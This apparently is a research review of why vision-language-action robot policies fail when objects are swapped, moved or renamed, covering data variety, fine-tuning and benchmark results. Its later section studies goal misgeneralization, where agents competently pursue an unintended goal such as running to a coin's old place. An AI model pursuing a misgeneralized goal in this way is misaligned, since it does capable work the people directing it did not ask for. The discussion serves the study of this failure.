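The first version of the method damaged the policy. The table gives success rates on LIBERO-Object from early runs trained only on that suite.

| Altered scenes added | Standard scenes | Swapped objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 0.0% |
| Mirrored front to back | 23.8% | 3.0% |
| Mirrored left to right | 93.2% | 1.0% |
| Mirrored front to back, then shifted | 97.4% | 1.6% |

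Chen, Hou and colleagues explain that mirroring these scenes from front to back changes the correct movement but leaves the most prominent items in similar parts of the image. The new data contradicted the instruction shortcut but gave the policy no clear visual cue to replace it. Shifting the objects as well made the two scenes look different and restored ordinary performance, which supports this explanation. The drop is still surprisingly large, because a policy that picked one of the two movements at random and kept to it should have succeeded about half the time. The policy in the experiment may have picked again with each new action chunk.

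In the last column of the table, adding scenes that the policy could tell apart did not harm it, but it still almost never reached a swapped object. With a handful of layouts per task, a policy could perhaps memorize one movement for each layout without looking for the named object. Chen, Hou and colleagues reached the 71% success rate on swapped objects only when they trained on all four suites together, and they also fine-tuned the network differently in those runs.

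More data of the original kind didn't substitute for the new scenes. The ordinary policy was trained on 25%, 50% and 100% of LIBERO's demonstrations for the same number of steps. Going from 25% to 100% of the demonstrations raised success with swapped objects from 53.6% to 55.4% on Spatial, from 36.0% to 40.2% on Goal and from 14.4% to 15.2% on Long, but success on Object fell from 39.6% to 23.8%. The fall on Object may be partly noise, since each amount had only one training run, but every score remained at least 34 points below the score in standard scenes.

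More training in the original scenes didn't help either. After the imitation stage, Chen, Hou and colleagues trained the ordinary policy further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for completing the tasks. Its scores with swapped objects and changed requests moved by no more than 4 points. In the original scenes, a policy earns the same reward for remembering where the object is as for finding it.

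The retrained policy also didn't learn distinctions that were missing from the data. In LIBERO-Spatial trials with a new destination, the original policy took the bowl to the old destination in 29 of 30 trials, while the retrained policy did so in 3. When the instruction instead named a different object to pick up, the retrained policy completed the original task 70% of the time, about as often as the original policy (73%). The four suites include several destinations, but every instruction in Spatial names the same black bowl, so the policy could learn those tasks without using the object's name.

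### Four layouts with the same number of demonstrations

Chen, Hou and colleagues held the amount of data constant in an experiment on a physical UR5e arm. The robot had to pick up a Coke can, a coffee can, a candy or a purple cube and put it in a box. They trained one policy on 400 demonstrations in a single layout and two others on 400 demonstrations each, spread over the original layout and three mirror images of it, which people set up and demonstrated by hand. One of these two policies was trained on paired demonstrations.

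| Test | One layout | Four layouts | Four layouts, in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original positions | 40 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| New positions | 3 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| New positions and an unfamiliar object | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| The two cans swapped | 4 of 20 | 12 of 14 | 20 of 20 |

This is the cleanest evidence that variety in the demonstrations matters, because the robot, the starting network and the number of demonstrations were the same. The step from 3 to 30 is far too large to be chance, but the step from 30 to 35 could be. A policy trained on 100 demonstrations in the single layout did about as badly at new positions as one trained on 400.

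The swap is the strictest test of whether the policy finds the object by name, because a policy that takes whatever is near a familiar spot could pick up the wrong can. One of the mirrored layouts matched the swapped arrangement, so Chen, Hou and colleagues ran this test on separate policies trained without that layout.

They also tested pairing on its own in CALVIN, the benchmark with chains of five instructions. Its three training scenes place the drawer, switch and other fixtures differently, so the original data contain the same instruction with different correct movements. Training π0.5 on pairs of such demonstrations raised the share of completed five-task chains in a fourth scene from 58% to 76%, without any new data. Each figure comes from one training run. Pairing also changes how often training uses each demonstration, and the two halves of a pair receive the same random noise,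 so the cause of the gain is unclear. Still, the gain shows that ordinary training can fail to make full use of the needed contrast even when the demonstrations contain it.

### Shortcuts that survive random layouts

Random object positions don't rule out every shortcut. In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on a physical two-armed robot that had to put a named object in a named container. Each layout had six objects and three containers drawn from a pool of 100 items and placed at random, so the policy couldn't infer the target's position from the instruction alone. The policy succeeded in 42% of 50 new layouts. In separate tests, an irrelevant object near the wrist camera diverted it in 68% of trials, and it went on to lift after closing its gripper on nothing in 82% of trials.

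Both errors follow from the demonstrations. In the recordings, the target fills the wrist camera's view as the person steers towards it, and a lift follows every time the gripper closes. The policy therefore never had to check whether the target was in view or whether the grasp had worked.

PerturBot adds three kinds of training data. An image editor inserts extra objects into the wrist images, away from the path of the hand. A language model writes more detailed descriptions of each movement. The third kind is 400 short recordings of random motions and failed grasps, with new labels for what the arm actually did, such as moving the empty gripper to the left. With all three, success rose to 84%, diversions fell to 20%, and lifts after an empty grasp fell to 24%.

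The table compares these additions with collecting more demonstrations. The last two columns give the share of empty grasps that the robot followed with a lift.

| Demonstrations | Success, ordinary training | Success, PerturBot | Empty lifts, ordinary training | Empty lifts, PerturBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 30% | 48% | 86% | 46% |
| 250 | 36% | 66% | 84% | 34% |
| 500 | 42% | 84% | 82% | 24% |
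| 1,000 | 48% | 96% | 80% | 18% |

Training on eight times as many ordinary demonstrations raised success by 18 points but barely changed how often the robot made the lifting motion with an empty gripper. The comparison somewhat favors PerturBot, because the demonstration count leaves out the 400 extra recordings.

Controls that added the same amount of data suggest that its content matters. Replacing the failed and random recordings with more successful demonstrations left empty lifts at 80%, while adding only the failed recordings cut them to 52%. When Liu, Sima and colleagues inserted objects anywhere in the wrist image, including in the path of the hand, success fell to 40%, slightly below the unmodified policy's rate. The recorded movement would have hit the objects in the hand's path, so it was no longer a correct example.

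A policy can also resist distraction by not looking. Without its wrist camera, π0.5 was diverted in only 12% of trials but completed only 26% of the tasks. The group therefore proposes a score, GroundFscore, that combines the two kinds of change. $R$ measures how much the predicted movement changes when it should stay the same, for instance after a paraphrase, and $S$ is the share of the required change that the policy makes when the correct movement does change:

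$$\mathrm{GF}=\frac{2S(1-R)}{S+(1-R)}$$

A policy that ignores its input has $R=0$ and $S=0$ and scores zero, although it looks perfectly robust to nuisance changes. A policy with $S=0.6$ and $R=0.3$ scores 0.65. Computing the score takes no robot trials. Across 36 trained copies, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with performance on the targeted tests, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary success rate.

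### New places or more repetitions

The largest study of this trade-off, *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024), instead trained a separate diffusion policy for each task, such as pouring water from a bottle. The team recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on physical robots. They tested each policy only with new objects or in new places. People scored each stage of the task, and the scores ran from 0 to 1.

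The gap $Y$ between the score and 1 shrank roughly as a power law, $Y=\beta X^{\alpha}$, where $X$ is the number of training environments or objects and $\alpha$ is negative. For placing a computer mouse on its pad, the predicted requirement for a score of 0.99 is 1,191 environments, each with its own object. Since 32 such environments gave a score of 0.93, the gap should roughly halve each time the number of environments quadruples.

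Scores did not follow such a law when demonstrations were repeated in the same places. With 16 environments and 64 objects, they stopped improving at about 800 of the 6,400 available demonstrations. Lin, Hu and colleagues recommend about 32 environments, a different object in each, and 50 demonstrations for each environment-object pair. Policies trained this way succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of trials on four tasks, in eight new environments with new objects.

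Giving every environment its own object does no harm here because each policy learns only one task, so recognizing the room doesn't help it work out which task to do. A similar arrangement, in which each task had its own viewpoint, made MiniVLA fail. Because each policy learns only one task, the study also can't show whether variety teaches a policy to choose among objects by name.

*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) tests that ability with policies that pick one named object out of several. Software agents generated datasets of up to 100,000 demonstrations. Success was close to published LIBERO results when object positions varied as little as they do in LIBERO, but dropped to 2% when objects could be anywhere in the workspace. The paper concludes that more data alone doesn't solve this. In the PerturBot tests, π0.5 did much better with randomly placed objects after training on only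 500 demonstrations, so the result may depend strongly on the model and the training set-up.

### How much of the failure the data explain

The UR5e experiment shows that a lack of variety in the demonstrations can cause a policy to fail at new positions, since nothing else about the single-layout policy needed to change. Lack of variety may not fully explain the failures on LIBERO. Even with altered scenes in its training data, π0.5 completed only 59% of the trials with swapped objects, compared with more than 92% in standard scenes.

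Policies trained on the same demonstrations can also behave differently. After fine-tuning on LIBERO's original data, the official copy of π0.5, in which all parameters were trained, completed 18.2% of the LIBERO-Object trials with swapped objects, while copies with a frozen language part completed 38.3%. On LIBERO-Spatial's new tasks, the official copy did better, completing 53.0% of trials compared with 22.3% for the frozen copies. The two versions also differed in other training settings, but the gaps suggest that what a policy learns from narrow data depends on how it is fine-tuned.

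If a policy improves after training on altered demonstrations, that doesn't show the original policy couldn't find the object. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the direct route from the instruction to the arm, π0.5 reached moved objects more than twice as often without any new training. The altered demonstrations may have partly taught it to use an ability it already had.

Variety in the robot data may not be enough to create that ability. Lin, Hu and colleagues trained their water-pouring policy on the same varied demonstrations with different image networks. The policy scored 0.90 when they started from a network pretrained on ordinary photographs and continued training all of it, 0.03 when they started from random weights, and 0.00 when they kept the pretrained network frozen.

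## Tests on physical robots

Most of the failures counted so far happened in simulation. Some have also occurred on physical arms, including the UR5e arm that Chen, Hou and colleagues trained in a single layout. In *THE COLOSSEUM*, a physical arm and a simulated one responded to the same changes in broadly similar ways. In later tests with real carrots, grapes and toy bolts, some policies failed when an object was moved 5 cm, while another followed a bin that a person had pushed aside mid-task.

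### Objects moved by a few centimetres

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Affordance Field Intervention*, fine-tuned π0 on 68 to 80 demonstrations for each of four tasks: putting a carrot in a pot, taking the lid off a pot, putting a pen in a holder, and stacking one roll of tape on another. A small arm with a wrist camera and a front camera attempted each task 20 times in the training setting and 20 times under each of four changes. Each number in the table is a total out of 80 across the four tasks. The last column is for π0 with an added 3D map of the target.

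| Test | π0 | π0 with the map |
|---|---|---|
| Training setting | 71 | 79 |
| Objects moved | 34 | 56 |
| New colours | 59 | 72 |
| Different object, or an obstacle added | 48 | 65 |
| Black table instead of white | 36 | 63 |

In the second row, the carrot was about 15 cm from its training position, and the objects in the other three tasks had moved by at most 5 cm. Even in those three tasks, π0's successes fell from 54 to 28 out of 60. The researchers tested π0.5 only on the tape task, where its successes fell from 20 to 7 out of 20.

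Xu, Wang and colleagues call this failure, in which the arm follows a remembered path to where the object used to be, a memory trap. They give examples but counted only successes, so it is unclear how often the arm went to the old place. A remembered path also can't explain every failure, because changing the table from white to black halved π0's successes even though the old path would still have worked. New backgrounds hurt π0 much less in LIBERO's simulator, but Xie and colleagues had also found that a new table surface was one of the hardest changes for a physical robot.

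In another test, the researchers moved the target along one or both axes of the table. They don't name the task, but the scores match those for the carrot task. Each score is out of 20.

| Displacement | π0 | π0 with the map |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| 10 cm along one axis | 3 | 8 |
| 15 cm along the same axis | 1 | 3 |
| 10 cm along the other axis | 4 | 10 |
| 15 cm along the other axis | 0 | 2 |
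| 10 cm along both axes | 6 | 13 |

The last position is 14 cm from the original, yet π0 did better there than at 10 cm along either axis. Xu, Wang and colleagues suspect that the demonstrations covered that direction better. Distance alone also predicted performance poorly in simulation.

### What a map of the target repairs

The map gives the robot the object's location from outside the policy. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, splits the instruction into steps and names the object that matters in each. A second program outlines that object in the camera image, and a depth camera converts the outline into a position in space. The system then assigns a cost to every small cube of the workspace:

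$$V=w_t\,V_{\text{target}}+w_o\,V_{\text{obstacle}}$$

$V_{\text{target}}$ grows with distance from the object, $V_{\text{obstacle}}$ is high near anything the arm could hit, and $w_t$ and $w_o$ are their weights.

π0 controls the arm until the hand has almost stopped while still far from the target. The system treats this as a sign of a memory trap and moves the hand back to the cheapest of its recent positions. From there the hand visits several cheap points nearby, and π0 proposes eight action chunks at each. The system adds up $V$ along every proposed path, and the robot carries out the proposal with the lowest total.

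The policy's weights don't change, so the gain from 34 to 56 successes with moved objects shows that π0 could often finish the task once something else guided it to the right place. The map alone would not have been enough. ReKep, a planner that also uses a vision-language model but has no learned policy, did almost as well when the carrot moved (7 successes out of 20) as in the training setting (8 out of 20), but it was clumsy in both. Blocking the direct route in π0.5 had pointed to the same conclusion in simulation.

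The map also helped when the objects hadn't moved, adding 27 successes on the black table and 8 in the training setting. Part of the benefit may come from getting a second attempt. When the researchers removed the step back, successes with the moved carrot fell from 13 to 8 out of 20, close to the 6 that π0 achieved alone. They didn't test a version in which the arm steps back and tries again without the map, which would separate the two effects.

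The map's correct location helped little when the carrot was 15 cm away along one axis. π0's successes rose only from 1 to 3 and from 0 to 2, presumably because its proposals still led elsewhere or ended in a bad grasp.

### Picking the same spot twice

*VILAS* (An, Khezam and colleagues, 2026) reports a different kind of repetition in a test of three grape-picking policies. The arm had to pick three of ten grapes, scattered at random over an area of 30 by 40 cm, and put them in a box one after another. Each policy learned from the same 100 demonstrations and had 50 trials.

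| | π0 | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered at least one grape | 70% | 84% | 82% |
| Delivered at least two | 22% | 36% | 58% |
| Second row as a share of the first | 31% | 43% | 71% |
| Time between looks at the scene | 2.5 s | 2.5 s | 0.8 s |

After picking the first grape, π0 and π0.5 tended to return to the same spot instead of going to another grape. GR00T N1.6 did this less, but it searched mainly near the previous grasp and missed grapes further away. The researchers noticed these patterns during the trials but didn't count how often they occurred. Dropped grapes also lowered the scores of π0 and π0.5, so the second row doesn't measure how often the arm went back.

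An, Khezam and colleagues blame demonstrations whose layouts varied too little. That explanation doesn't fit well, because the grapes were also placed at random in training, and the spot the arm returned to came from the current trial, not from the demonstrations. Another possible cause is that π0 and π0.5 act on the current images and joint readings, with no record of what they have done. After the first pick, nine of the ten grapes are still in place, so the scene looks much the same, and a policy with no memory may make much the same choice.

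The same limitation is easier to see in tasks that require counting. In *VLA-REPLICA*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a test bench that costs about $1,050, with a small arm inside a photographer's light box so that other laboratories can copy the lighting and camera views. They fine-tuned each pretrained policy on 500 demonstrations of ten tasks. They then tested each policy once on each of 50 scenes like those in training and 40 scenes with new colours, shapes or numbers of repetitions. π0.5 completed 54% of the familiar scenes and 35% of the changed ones, π0 34% and 30%, and SmolVLA 26% and 30%. Policies trained from scratch on the same demonstrations completed 12% to 18% of the familiar scenes and 2.5% to 7.5% of the changed ones.

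Two of the ten tasks had no changed version. The next table covers the other eight and separates those that involve counting, such as pressing a button three times, from the rest.

| Policy | Other tasks, training setting | Other tasks, changed | Counting, training setting | Counting, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 17 of 25 | 12 of 25 | 5 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| π0 | 11 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 3 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
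| SmolVLA | 8 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

New colours and shapes hurt these policies' performance little or not at all, and even π0.5's drop from 17 to 12 could be chance. The policies were poor at counting throughout. When asked to shake the pepper twice, they kept shaking it and never put it down. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a failure to track repeated actions.

Low scores on a single home-made bench could be due to the bench itself, so someone unfamiliar with the project built a second one elsewhere. On the five highest-scoring tasks in the training setting, π0.5 succeeded in 72% of trials on the first bench and 68% on the second. The benchmark is less informative about memorized places, because its test scenes put objects at positions not used in the demonstrations but always within the area they covered, and never swap two objects.

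### Arms that follow the change

The best evidence from physical robots against memorized places comes from *AIRoA-0* (Wu, Ota and colleagues, 2026), a two-armed system announced in November. It started from π0.5's public weights and trained on 16,151 hours of people doing tasks with handheld grippers. The robot uses the same grippers and sees only through a camera on each wrist.

In one run, the robot was sorting toy parts by colour. As an arm came down with a green part, a person pushed the row of bins aside, leaving the red bin under the gripper. The arm moved across to the green bin in one continuous motion and dropped the part there. Later the person swapped the green and yellow bins, and the robot again put the next green part in the green bin. A policy that returned to the green bin's old position would have failed both times.

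This result comes from only two responses in a single run. A policy that responded correctly just 22% of the time would still get both right in about one run in twenty ($0.22^2\approx0.05$), and that doesn't account for the researchers choosing which run to show. The run therefore shows that the system can redirect its arm, but it provides very little evidence of how often it does.

Wu and colleagues did count ordinary trials, running 15 on each of ten tasks at a site where they had recorded no training data. Their system averaged 78%, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. π0.5, fine-tuned on the same task demonstrations and with its best settings chosen for each task, averaged 27%. The comparison shows how much the whole system adds to π0.5 but doesn't identify the cause, because the handheld pretraining came with several new components. One stores the arms' last ten readings, and another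 predicts which stage of the task the robot has reached. Both supply the kind of information that the grape-picking policies lacked.

Companies have mostly tested their models in unfamiliar surroundings rather than by moving one object at a time. When Physical Intelligence released π0.5 in April 2025, it noted that researchers had evaluated π0 and other recent VLAs in settings that closely matched their training. It claimed that the new model showed "meaningful generalization to entirely new environments" but called it "far from perfect". Cleaning a kitchen in a home that was not in the training data is a hard test for a lookup policy, because no demonstration shows where that kitchen's plates are.

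Physical Intelligence next tried a wider range of tasks. Its *π0.7* (2026) describes the first signs that a model can recombine skills from different tasks, for example to use new kitchen appliances. It also describes a robot that folded laundry although the training data contained no examples of that robot doing so. The accompanying paper, also titled *π0.7* (2026), reports that the model can operate an espresso machine without further training.

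Google DeepMind has shown comparable results. In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) described a humanoid that walked to a table, picked up a watering can and put it in a green bin on the bottom shelf. A smaller model adapted to new two-armed robots, typically with fewer than 200 examples. The announcement includes no success rates. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) described the next model as the company's most capable VLA, with better dexterity, reliability and safety in real-world environments.

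### Why the results differ

Broad training data probably explains much of the gap between these results. Xu, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on fewer than 100 demonstrations per task, and their pot stood in the same place in every lid demonstration. The experiments on the UR5e arm and with π0's two cameras that changed only the demonstrations support this explanation. Broad pretraining alone doesn't seem to be enough, since π0.5 can clean unfamiliar kitchens but failed after narrow fine-tuning when a roll of tape moved by 5 cm.

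Wu and colleagues found that each doubling of pretraining data lowered prediction error on unseen demonstrations, after fine-tuning, by only about 2.4%, so going from 1,000 to 16,000 hours lowered it by about 9%. They didn't repeat the moved-bin test on models trained with less data, so the link between more data and the ability to redirect the arm is a guess.

How often a policy takes in new images matters when something moves during the task. In the grape test, π0 went 2.5 seconds between new images, long enough for an arm moving at 20 cm per second to travel 50 cm. For GR00T N1.6 the gap was 0.8 seconds, or 16 cm at the same speed. The AIRoA-0 system takes in new images several times a second. It prepares each chunk in two steps, a large one that settles most of the movement and a small correction based on the newest images just before the arm moves.

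Frequent image updates can't correct an arm that is heading for the wrong target, though. In simulation, π0.5 received new images throughout each trial and still usually closed its gripper at the training position after a swap. The grapes also didn't move on their own. If the recordings ran at 20 frames per second, a 1,200-frame demonstration lasted a minute, or about 20 seconds per grape. At that pace, even π0 would have received new images about eight times per grape, so slow updates are unlikely to be the main reason it went back to the same spot.

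How the policy receives the arm's position may matter as much. AIRoA-0's network receives the position of one gripper relative to the other, but no position relative to the robot's base or the room. It predicts each movement relative to where the gripper is now. Because it also has only wrist cameras, it has no direct way to store "the green bin is 40 cm to the left of the base". Zhao and colleagues had found that a policy without position readings kept working when the table's height changed, provided it predicted relative movements. Nobody has tested whether AIRoA-0's design explains the response to the moved bins.

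Displacements are hard to compare across these studies because the tasks tolerate different amounts of error. The bins moved by roughly the width of one bin, but a bin has a wide opening, so the arm could release the part a few centimetres off centre and still succeed. Grasping a pen or a pot lid allows much less error, so a 5 cm shift can be the harder test. In some of π0's failures after such shifts, the arm may have gone to the right object and missed the grasp.

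A selected video of a success or a failure can show that a behaviour is possible, but only counted trials can show how common it is. Neither the study of memory traps nor the grape test counted how often the arm returned to an old spot, and the AIRoA-0 study didn't count how often the arm followed a moved bin. Zhang and colleagues swapped two objects many times in simulation and recorded where the gripper first closed, but this experiment is missing on physical robots. The experiment became easier to run on Physical Intelligence's latest models in October 2026, when the company opened a test version of a service that lets outside groups fine-tune those models and use them on their own robots.

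## What the failures say about learned goals

Jiang, Cao and colleagues tested what a physical robot does when only the request changes. In six tabletop scenes, they asked for a visible object other than the usual one. π0.5 went for the usual object in 80.8% of trials and completed the usual task in 74.2%. GR00T N1.7 went for it in 94.2% and completed the task in 90.8%. The two models carried out the request in only 5.8% and 3.3% of trials, respectively. Once the arm set off towards the usual object, it nearly always finished the usual task, which a robot that had simply broken down would not do. Nobody has yet swapped two objects on a physical robot and counted where the arm went.

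### How goal misgeneralization differs from lost skill

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on simple video games, using rewards instead of demonstrations. In CoinRun, the only reward came from reaching a coin, which always stood at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles and enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent acts capably in a new situation but scores badly because it appears to optimize something other than its training reward. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent does nothing sensible.

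To make the distinction measurable, they compare two explanations of the route $\tau$ that an agent takes:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first sum runs over possible goals $R$ and measures how likely the route would be for something pursuing each goal. The second runs over devices $d$, fixed rules that assign actions to situations without any goal. The weights $\eta$ are how plausible each goal or rule is beforehand. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization if the score is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is, on average, the larger of the two probabilities. On a small grid, routes that led to the goal's old square had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, the same as routes that always found the goal. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere.

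The robot policies here learned mostly from demonstrations, with no reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines this kind of failure for any learning system. In a new situation, the system is capable of the intended task, but its behaviour fits some other task. The paper provisionally counts a system as capable if it needs little tuning, compared with learning from scratch, to do the task well. The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally or to desire anything.

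In one of their examples, an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, a change that resembles moving a camera, the agent lost its skill and got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the bot and collected penalties, which is goal misgeneralization.

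The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a system that better predicts the effects of its actions will make fewer execution errors, but may also pursue a wrong goal more competently. Better grasping helps a robot that drops the soup, but if a robot fetches the butter instead of the soup, better grasping makes it more reliable at fetching butter.

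### Sorting the robot failures

| Change | What the arm did | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| Third-person camera moved | w²VLA mostly failed even with the target marked in its images | Lost skill |
| Distractors added | π0 usually came near the right object but seldom completed the task | Mostly lost skill |
| Objects anywhere on the table | SmolVLA grasped smoothly at arbitrary spots | Lost skill |
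| Target removed | The gripper closed on the empty spot | Unclear |
| Two objects swapped | Five policies nearly always closed at the training place | Wrong goal, if the policy could have found the object |
| Another object requested | π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 usually completed the scene's usual task | Wrong goal, on the same condition |

The distractor result fits a wider pattern. Fang, Zhang and colleagues found that most policies built on a vision-language model approached the right object in 80% to 100% of trials, even in unfamiliar conditions, while their success rates fell drastically. Approaching the right object is a lenient measure, but when a policy reaches the carrot and can't lift it, the failure didn't come from choosing the wrong object.

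Smooth motion does not show that a policy has learned a goal. When *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* placed five objects anywhere on the table, SmolVLA ended within 5 cm of the requested object in 4% of trials and grasped any object in 12%. Its movements looked confident but served no identifiable task, so the failure is not goal misgeneralization under the definition by Shah and colleagues.

The failures with swapped objects are harder to classify because the models may not all meet the capability condition. Adjusting signals inside π0.5 more than doubled its success in these trials without further training, so it could do more than it had shown. The same adjustment did almost nothing for π0. On a physical arm, π0 completed many more tasks with moved objects when an outside system supplied a map of the target, so it could grasp in new places but perhaps couldn't connect the object's name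 with its position. If finding a named object is a skill, π0 lacks it and doesn't meet the strict definition. Under the looser definition by Langosco and colleagues, π0 qualifies if a destination explains its route better than a fixed rule does.

### Three readings of the wrong goal

A single failure is rarely enough to determine what goal a policy learned. The CoinRun agent might have learned to run right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so it had learned to run right. The robot results similarly have three possible explanations: the policy goes to a place, it carries out a familiar task, or it goes for the named object but a stronger habit interferes.

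π0's behavior best fits a learned goal of going to a place. When the request changed within the same scene, π0 nearly always closed its gripper at the requested object's training place. Zhang and colleagues also swapped the objects and stopped π0's image tokens from taking in the instruction. In 198 of 200 trials, the gripper still closed at one of the two places where LIBERO-Object's targets stand in training.

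This interpretation also explains why policies learn so little from LIBERO's small random shifts. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes where the cheese always lay in a region near the upper right corner. The agents kept using location as a cue until that region was quite large.

A learned fixed point on the table doesn't fully explain π0.5's behavior, however. The policy followed objects, and even substitutes for them, placed 10 cm from the original position. *Breaking Lock-In* (Huang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes another case that a stored position can't explain. If every demonstration picks up bread from among randomly placed foods, the policy goes for the bread even when someone asks for an apple, so it must be finding the bread by sight.

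Some policies may have learned to carry out the familiar task. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA always went to the scene's usual target when the request changed. For π0.5, the familiar task seems to depend on the words as well as the scene. When Jiang, Cao and colleagues replaced the object names in the instructions with random nouns, π0.5 still completed 96.6% of the original LIBERO-Object tasks, compared with 98.2% normally. It completed 81.5% on LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share a scene, so the remaining words must have been enough to identify most tasks.

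An unrelated sentence lowered these scores to 64.9% and 11.7%. This drop is evidence against the policy using only the scene, although a strange sentence might also disrupt the network for other reasons. π0 is a clearer exception because it never went to the scene's usual target after such a change.

One reading of the failures is that the policies learned to fetch the named object, but a stronger habit can override that goal. The evidence comes almost entirely from π0.5, which reached for swapped objects more than twice as often when the direct route from the instruction to the arm was blocked. The block added no information about the object's location, so π0.5 must already have had some. Zhang and colleagues also found that the action tokens pay less attention to an object the further it is from the gripper, even while the object's name still directs attention to it. That may be why a habit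 that sets the arm's initial direction is hard to correct later. The reading fails for π0, and for the BBQ sauce, whose name doesn't single it out in the image.

The task reading fits OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and most SmolVLA trials, while the place reading fits π0 and π0-FAST. π0.5 seems to be drawn weakly to the named object and strongly to that object's old place. For GR00T N1.7, the results don't distinguish between the two readings.

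### Objections to speaking of goals

A sceptic could say that a policy that returns to the soup's old place has stored only movements and no goal. Retrieval from demonstrations passes most of LIBERO and, by design, should often go to the same wrong places. Langosco and colleagues lend this view some support because they expect agents to memorize simple action sequences unless training is varied enough to teach robust skills, and LIBERO's demonstrations are not varied. In the PerturBot tests, π0.5 usually went on to lift after closing its gripper on nothing, whereas a policy that aimed to hold the object would have tried again.

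The definition by Shah and colleagues concerns only behaviour, so even a lookup table could meet it. Meeting it tells us little by itself, because almost any wrong behaviour performs some task. Attributing a goal to a policy is useful when it helps us predict what the policy will do in scenes that no demonstration covered. If π0.5 had learned to "take what stands near the old place", we would expect it to pick up the displaced substitute, which we would not expect from a stored movement. Chen, Hou and colleagues call such trials "retrieval-like" to describe what the robot did, without claiming to know the mechanism.

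The grid experiment suggests a sharper test: swap the objects and also start the arm from unfamiliar poses. This would show whether the policy has learned a destination, in which case the arm would reach the object's old location from any pose, or only a route, in which case it would wander off. None of the robot studies did this. With the objects in their usual places, π0 almost always failed from the new starting poses in LIBERO-Plus, while π0.5 completed about half of the trials or more. The evidence for a learned goal therefore seems stronger for π0.5 than for π0, though π0 may have failed for other reasons, such as an unfamiliar view of the arm.

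Faults in the benchmarks account for some of the worst scores, such as the near-zero results for new tasks in LIBERO-PRO, but the swap results did not depend on the faulty code. Jiang, Tan and colleagues object that the altered scenes lie outside the training data. That is a fair objection to calling the failures overfitting, but not to calling them goal misgeneralization, which is by definition a failure in new situations.

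Their own tests show that policies can fail without a new situation. In SimplerEnv, a benchmark that recreates real robot setups in simulation, the usual task is to stack a green block on a yellow one. They instead asked for yellow on green, a request about as common in the training data. The success rates of the two lower-scoring policies, CogACT and InternVLA-M1, fell more under this change than under any other, while two stronger policies held up.

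### How much narrow fine-tuning explains

Most of these policies had been fine-tuned on a few hundred or a few thousand demonstrations, and the fine-tuning may have caused the failures. Huang, Shao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning π0.5 on 80 or 100 demonstrations per task, with a single instruction for each task. They then changed one part of the instruction, for example asking for a red or blue mug instead of a green one, or for the left cup instead of the right.

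They added two remedies. During fine-tuning, they used a penalty to keep the image encoder's weights close to their pretrained values. At test time, they exaggerated the difference between the policy's movements for the new instruction and for the trained one, much as Fang, Feng and colleagues did for movements with and without an instruction.

The table adds up successes over tasks, with 20 trials for each.

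| Version | New object named (60 trials) | New position or label named (80 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated difference only | 18 | 0 |
| Penalty only | 50 | 0 |
| Both | 55 | 51 |
| Frozen image encoder and exaggerated difference | 43 | 25 |

With the penalty alone, π0.5 mostly went to the newly named object, so ordinary fine-tuning had damaged an ability the pretrained model already had. But the policy never followed position words until the researchers exaggerated the difference, which fits the idea that a stronger habit was overriding a useful signal.

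Fine-tuning is only part of the cause. In π0, the link between an object's name and its position was already weak before any training on LIBERO. Models can also learn shortcuts from varied robot data. *LangForce* reports that a model trained without instructions on two large and varied robot datasets reached a training loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for a model that received them. The instructions helped, but the model without them could still predict much of the movement from the images alone. It succeeded in almost no trials in SimplerEnv.

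### What success rates can verify

Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026), in *Position*, argue that current tests can't show where a VLA's abilities come from. They split a policy's information into $z^{\text{sem}}$, what the vision-language part extracts from the image and instruction, and $z^{\text{phys}}$, physical properties such as weight and friction. In their account, the field assumes without testing it that

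$$\pi(a\mid z^{\text{sem}},z^{\text{phys}})\approx\pi(a\mid z^{\text{sem}})$$

so that understanding the task would be enough to choose the right action $a$. A success rate can't test this, because a policy may succeed through understanding, physical competence or overlap between test and training. An object that is new to the robot data may also be familiar from web pretraining, which hides the source of the ability. And because benchmarks ask only for feasible tasks, they can't reveal whether fine-tuning has destroyed a model's judgement of what is feasible.

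One proposal is to vary one factor while holding the other fixed. For example, a tester could ask for "the heavier cup" among cups that look alike and score the choice separately from the lift.

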